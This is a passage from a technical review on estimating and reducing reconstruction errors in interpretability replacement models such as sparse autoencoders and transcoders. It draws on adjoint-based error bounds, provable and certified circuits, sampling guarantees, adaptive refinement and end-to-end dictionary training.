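| Gemma-2-2B | 4,152 | 95.0% | 7.6 |

On GPT-2, the failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the estimated L₃ was far larger than in the middle layers. This is also a concern for reconstruction errors, because Marks and colleagues found the linear estimate least accurate in early layers.

The estimated bound is not a certificate, because it failed in 18% of cases. The inequality itself is proven, so, rounding error aside, the estimated L₃ must have been too small in those cases. Three points along one direction can miss a place where the Hessian changes faster, so the method gives only a lower limit on L₃, whereas a guarantee requires an upper limit. The procedure also has little practical use for a single site, because the run at the end of the path already gives the exact effect.

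### Guaranteed bounds for linear equations

Guarantees are easier to get for linear equations. Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Error Estimation for Least-Squares Finite Element Methods*, study a family of linear equations that includes steady heat flow. They correct the computed J with an approximate adjoint, much as Giles and Süli do, and prove that

|true J − corrected J| ≤ C × η × η\*

where η measures how far the approximate solution is from satisfying its equations, and η\* does the same for the adjoint. Halving both cuts the bound to a quarter.

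The two-equation system from the section on adjoints has the same kind of bound, and we can calculate its C, which is the most A⁻¹ can stretch a vector, about 3.3. The residual of the approximate solution, (0.1, −0.5), has length 0.51. If we use (2.9, 1) as the adjoint instead of the correct (3, 1), the adjoint residual has length 0.1. The bound is then 3.3 × 0.51 × 0.1, or about 0.17, which is valid but 17 times the actual mistake of 0.01.

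Wu and Zhang prove that a suitable C exists for their equations, but their theorems do not give its value. Their bound therefore shows how fast the error shrinks and helps decide where to refine the mesh, but it can't guarantee that J is correct to within, say, 0.02.

The bound would not help with a neural network even if C were known. Backpropagation computes the adjoint exactly apart from rounding, so η\* and the bound would both be zero even when nonlinearity makes the estimate −λ·ε wrong.

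### Provable circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds on the outputs of nonlinear networks. They look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components, that gives nearly the same output as the full network when they set everything else to zero. Such a circuit is a crude replacement model. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a verification program to try to prove that no input in a given region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

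They tested four small image networks. Each region contained every image one could make by changing the input values of a few test images by up to a fixed amount. For comparison, they built circuits by checking the tolerance only on the test images.

| Task | Components | Largest change per input value | Output tolerance | Ordinary circuits within tolerance over the whole region | Average time to find a provable circuit |
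|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 2 logits | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2 logits | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5 logits | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 output units | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

An empirical bound may not hold even for inputs very close to those tested. The ordinary circuits met the tolerance on every image the researchers checked, but most exceeded it on some nearly identical image.

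The guarantees quickly become uninformative as the region grows. On the digits, a provable circuit needed about 16 of the 31 neurons when input values could change by 0.01, and about 29 when they could change by 0.05. The tolerances are also wide, since 2 logits is larger than many of the effects interpretability researchers study. Reducing the tolerance to 0.5 logits increased the circuit to 22 neurons.

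In principle, the same method could compare a language model with its replacement model, but GPT-2 small has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the digit network, which has 10,479. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) handle much larger networks, including GPT-2 small and the image models ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, by guaranteeing instead that a circuit's components are stable when the examples used to find it change. They take any method that finds a circuit from a set of examples and run it on 1,000 random subsets of those examples. A component enters the certified circuit only if the method selects it in nearly all of the runs. With 99.9% confidence, it would then stay in the circuit after a limited number of additions, deletions or substitutions in the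 set of examples. The limit is one change with their default settings for images, though they reached 59 with larger sets.

This guarantee covers the circuit's stability but does not bound the error in its output. If a gradient method underestimates an important early-layer error node in every subset, it will leave that node out each time, and the procedure will certify the omission.

### What a test can show about new prompts

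Each prompt needs its own estimate, and the accuracy of the estimates may differ from prompt to prompt.

Random sampling can provide a statistical guarantee. Suppose a researcher draws 59 prompts at random, picks one site at random on each, and finds that the estimate is never off by more than 0.2 logits. Then, with 95% confidence, the estimate is off by no more than 0.2 logits for at least 95% of all such pairs of prompts and sites. If more than 5% of pairs had larger errors, the chance that 59 random draws would include none of them would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The check needs 59 reruns regardless of the model's size.

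The remaining 5% may contain the errors that matter most, because a few components can account for most of the total error. Covering 99.9% of pairs with the same confidence takes 2,995 reruns. A guarantee about the worst site on each prompt, rather than a random one, requires measuring every site on all 59 prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, a 50-token prompt has 1,300 residual stream errors, so measuring them all on 59 prompts of that length takes 76,700 reruns.

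The guarantee also applies only to prompts from the same source as the sample, so a sample of ordinary text doesn't cover an unusual prompt such as the scrambled malware request. For a prompt like that, it is safer to delete the errors that the explanation depends on and rerun the model.

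## Using the estimate to choose which errors to reduce

An error estimate can also guide improvements to the replacement model. If a few layers account for most of the predicted change in J, improving the model at those layers should help more than spreading the same effort across all layers. Engineers use dual-weighted residuals to decide where to refine a simulation's mesh, and researchers have used similar ideas to train neural networks and sparse dictionaries.

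### The refinement loop

Adaptive finite element programs repeat four steps:

1. Solve the equations on the current mesh.
2. Estimate how much each cell contributes to the error in J.
3. Mark the cells with the largest contributions.
4. Split the marked cells into smaller ones and start again.

The program can mark either the worst cell alone or the smallest set of cells that accounts for a chosen fraction of the total. If four cells contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1, the program marks the first cell at 50% and the first two at 75%.

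Contributions with opposite signs complicate the marking. Govoeyi and Richter therefore divide the sum of the contributions' absolute values by the absolute value of their total, and aim for a ratio close to 1. They studied networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation at a sample of points. In one test, their simplest estimate predicted the total error in J accurately, but its local values swung far above and below zero and would have been a poor guide to where the network needed more training. Subtracting a second approximation of the adjoint made the swings much smaller. They then drew new training points with probability proportional to the size of the local estimate. On a five-dimensional problem, this reduced the final error in J to about a tenth of the error from ordinary training.

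### Adding layers where they help most

Hintermüller and colleagues apply the loop to the depth of a residual network. They treat depth as time, so each layer is one time step. Refining a step means splitting it in two, which adds a layer. They initialize the new layer's weights to the average of the weights on either side, then retrain the whole network.

Their J is the training objective, which is the classification loss plus a penalty on weights that are large or change quickly with depth. Its distance from the ideal value J\*, which a network with continuous depth would reach, satisfies

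|J\* − J| ≤ ½ Σₖ (aₖ + bₖ + cₖ) + |R|

For each step k, aₖ is the size of the adjoint equation's residual weighted by the error in the activations, and cₖ is the size of the network equation's residual weighted by the error in the adjoint. Because training also has to find the weights, there is a middle term, bₖ, which multiplies the residual of the condition for optimal weights by the error in those weights. R is cubic in the errors.

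The ideal network is unknown, so Hintermüller and colleagues replace it with smoother curves through the computed values and drop R. The resulting estimate was sometimes slightly too low for shallow networks.

In the harder test, networks sorted points on a plane into five classes. Each network grew from 2 steps to 15, and the table gives the average accuracy over ten random initializations.

| Where the new layers went | Stronger penalty | Weaker penalty |
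|---|---|---|
| Largest estimated contribution | 90.13% | 97.04% |
| Random step | 87.10% | 95.51% |
| Smallest estimated contribution | 80.36% | 86.71% |
| No refinement, 15 equal steps from the start | 88.24% | 95.82% |

The first three rows add the same number of layers, so the estimates identified useful places to add them. The case for refinement over 15 equal steps is weaker, because the gain was only one or two percentage points, less than the typical variation between initializations, and refinement took 9 to 11 times as long. Marking enough steps in each round to cover half of the total contribution, instead of marking one step at a time, cut the refinement time by almost half and changed the accuracy by less than a percentage point.

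Splitting a step did not always reduce its contribution. In 19 of 20 runs on a simpler problem with two spirals, at least one marked step contributed as much or more after splitting and retraining. A program therefore has to recompute the estimates after each round instead of working down the original list.

### The loop for a replacement model

For a set of SAEs or transcoders, the loop could run as follows:

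1. Choose J and a set of prompts.
2. Run one backward pass through the original network for each prompt, and compute |λ·ε| at every layer and token.
3. Average the scores within each layer, and list the tokens with the highest scores.
4. Give the high-scoring layers more features, or more active features per token. Add text that resembles the high-scoring tokens to the training data.
5. Retrain those stand-ins and compute the scores again on new prompts.

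Reducing error at a layer requires a different approach from reducing error at a token. All tokens share one dictionary per layer, so researchers can't add features at a single token the way an engineer can split a single mesh cell. They can only use a high-scoring token to identify what kind of text the dictionary handles badly.

The layer with the highest score is also not always the best one to improve. Enlarging a dictionary reduces its error more slowly than splitting a mesh cell does, and the gain may differ between layers. Suppose layer 8 has an average score of 0.4 and layer 20 has 0.3. If adding the same number of features would lower layer 8's score by 5% and layer 20's by 20%, the expected gains are 0.02 and 0.06, so the features should go to layer 20.

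Errors that cancel also complicate this choice, because repairing only one of them can increase the joint effect. If deleting one error raises J by 3 and deleting another lowers it by 2.9, deleting both raises J by only 0.1, ignoring interactions. If the first error is repaired perfectly, deleting the one that remains lowers J by 2.9. The repair still helps an analyst who wants to explain the first site, but anyone who plans to run all the stand-ins together should measure the joint effect before and after the repair.

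### When size and effect give opposite rankings

Dictionary training normally minimizes the squared error ‖ε‖². Training aimed at a single quantity of interest, J, would instead minimize (λ·ε)², the square of the estimated effect on J. The table compares these two losses for three errors. The gradient of J is (0.1, 2), as in the earlier worked example, and the gradient of a second quantity of interest, K, is (1, 0).

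| Error ε | Squared error | (λ·ε)² for J | (λ·ε)² for K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B: (0, 0.3) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 |
| C: (2, −0.1) | 4.01 | 0 | 4 |

By squared error, A is 11 times as bad as B. By estimated effect on J, B is 36 times as bad as A.

The size of a perturbation is also a poor guide to its effect in real networks. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) perturbed GPT-2's activations in random directions and found only a weak correlation between a perturbation's length and the change in the model's prediction loss. The change varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. The gradient estimate generally predicted the change better than length did, especially for small perturbations and in later layers. Because the perturbations were random, this result is only indirect evidence about reconstruction errors.

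Minimizing (λ·ε)² alone would be a mistake because it doesn't penalize errors like C, which is the longest of the three but has an estimated effect of zero on J. If C grew tenfold to (20, −1), the estimate would still be zero, but in the earlier example, where J = 0.1x₁ + x₂² and x₂ = 1, deleting this error would raise J by 1. Training against the linear estimate can therefore push errors to where the estimate fails. Keeping some weight on ‖ε‖² limits how large those errors can get.

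Another remedy is to cover many quantities at once. Let λ_y be the gradient of the log-probability of token y, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives it. For small errors, the KL divergence between the original next-token probabilities and the altered ones is about

½ Σ p(y)(λ_y·ε)² = ½ εᵀGε

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and G is the Fisher information matrix. The KL divergence is therefore half the average gradient-weighted squared error, with each possible next token taking a turn as the quantity of interest. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses the same matrix to measure how sensitive the output is to an SAE feature with direction v, which is vᵀGv. Ordinary SAE training in effect replaces G with the identity matrix. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes this mismatch as a limitation of standard SAEs,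 although its experiments do not compute G.

### Training dictionaries on the model's output

End-to-end SAEs minimize the KL divergence directly. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) put the SAE's reconstruction into the frozen model, ran the remaining layers, and trained the SAE to keep the output probabilities close to the original while using few features. This takes more compute than the linear estimate but accounts for the network's curvature. A second version also penalized squared error in later layers' activations. Neither version penalized error at the SAE's own layer.

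The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that do similar damage to the model's predictions.

| What the SAE was trained to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, each end-to-end version caused less than 45% of the loss increase that the ordinary SAE did, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. The SAE trained only on the output raised the loss less but had much larger activation errors, both at its own layer and at every later one.

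Olmo and colleagues use gradients more sparingly. Their gradient SAEs still minimize squared error, but they select the k active features by the score

zᵢ + β zᵢ |λ·vᵢ|

where zᵢ is the feature's usual score, vᵢ is its direction, λ is the gradient of the prediction loss, and β is a constant. The second term favors features whose removal would change the loss. On GPT-2 small, these SAEs raised the loss slightly less than ordinary TopK SAEs with equally many active features, and left fewer features permanently unused (34% against 43% with 32 active). Human raters found the two kinds about equally interpretable. One drawback is that the prediction loss depends on the actual next token, so the choice of features depends partly on text that the model has not yet read.

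Later work found that most of the benefit of end-to-end training can be obtained with little compute. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5–10% of a typical training run. This cut the rise in prediction loss by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, the method matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, except for SAEs with only 20 active features.

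Karvonen also left the dictionary unchanged and corrected its output with small add-on modules. Even a correction limited to two directions captured more than half of the benefit, and combining methods added little. Much of the damage from ordinary SAEs may therefore come from a shared error that is easy to fix. If so, a short fine-tune is worth trying before training a larger dictionary.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) instead keeps the SAE fixed and fine-tunes the language model to work with it. This closed 30–55% of the loss gap for single SAEs. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B at once, it reduced the prediction loss from 7.83 to 2.78. But the features then describe the adapted model, which may not compute its answers the same way the original does.

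### The right output by a different route

A replacement model trained to match outputs can produce the right output for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model outputs x₁ + x₂ and the true activation is (1, 0). A reconstruction of (0, 1) gives the right output, but a reader would attribute it to the wrong coordinate. The gradient-weighted error is also zero, because the gradient is λ = (1, 1) and the error is ε = (1, −1).

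Braun and colleagues raised this objection to their own method and found evidence for it. The large errors in later layers meant that the activations took a different path through the network. SAEs trained only on the output also learned quite different features when training started from a different random seed. Many dictionaries can therefore produce nearly the same outputs, and they can't all be the set of features the model uses.

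They responded with the version that also matches later activations. Its errors in later layers were close to those of an ordinary SAE, and its features were consistent across seeds. The table above suggests that it keeps most of the gains in sparsity and loss. Karvonen's fine-tune addresses the same worry by keeping the squared error at the SAE's own layer in the training objective.

But matching activations may not be enough. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders at all 28 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce how fine-tuning for reasoning had changed its MLPs. Besides matching outputs and activations, they used a "bridging loss", which runs the replacement model's activation at one layer through the original model's remaining layers and penalizes any change in the output. It also does the reverse, starting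 in the original model and finishing in the replacement. If the transcoders pass information in a form that only other transcoders can use, the original layers will produce the wrong output.

When Hu, Ward and colleagues left out the bridging loss, the squared error in the activations stayed low, but mixing original and replacement layers changed the output much more. Low activation error therefore did not guarantee that the original and replacement layers were interchangeable. With the bridging loss, replacing some of the layers always did less damage than replacing all of them, as we would expect if each replacement layer approximates its own original layer and does not need later layers to correct its errors.

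This is the strongest of the replies, but it comes from an easier problem. The adapters model only the difference between two versions of an MLP, which needs at most about 10 active features per layer, while the MLP from before fine-tuning computes the rest of the output. The bridging loss also tests only one switch between models at a time, although 28 layers can be mixed in 2²⁸ ways. Two layers that are interchangeable on ordinary text can still respond differently when a researcher intervenes on a feature.

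### Errors that matter for something else

Training for one quantity of interest can leave errors that strongly affect another. Error C in the earlier table has no estimated effect on J but the largest on K. Similarly, a dictionary refined for the choice between "is" and "are" could still be poor at representing whether a request is harmful.

The KL divergence covers every possible next token, but it is averaged over the training text. A direction that matters only on rare prompts adds little to that average, so training does little to make the SAE represent it. Braun and colleagues found a direction that had little effect on GPT-2's outputs. The ordinary SAE represented it faithfully, but the SAE trained on outputs and later activations did not. Omitting this direction makes sense if the goal is to explain typical predictions, but not if an analyst wants to know everything the activation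 contains.

Karvonen found a similar trade-off on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful SAE features are. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning on outputs made single features match known concepts better and helped researchers change one fact about a subject without changing others. But it made the features worse for removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

An analyst interested in several quantities can compute |λ·ε| for each, put the scores on a common scale, and refine wherever any score is high. Each extra quantity requires one more backward pass per prompt, which takes little compute compared with retraining a dictionary. The final check should use exact deletion effects, including effects on some quantities that were not used in the refinement.
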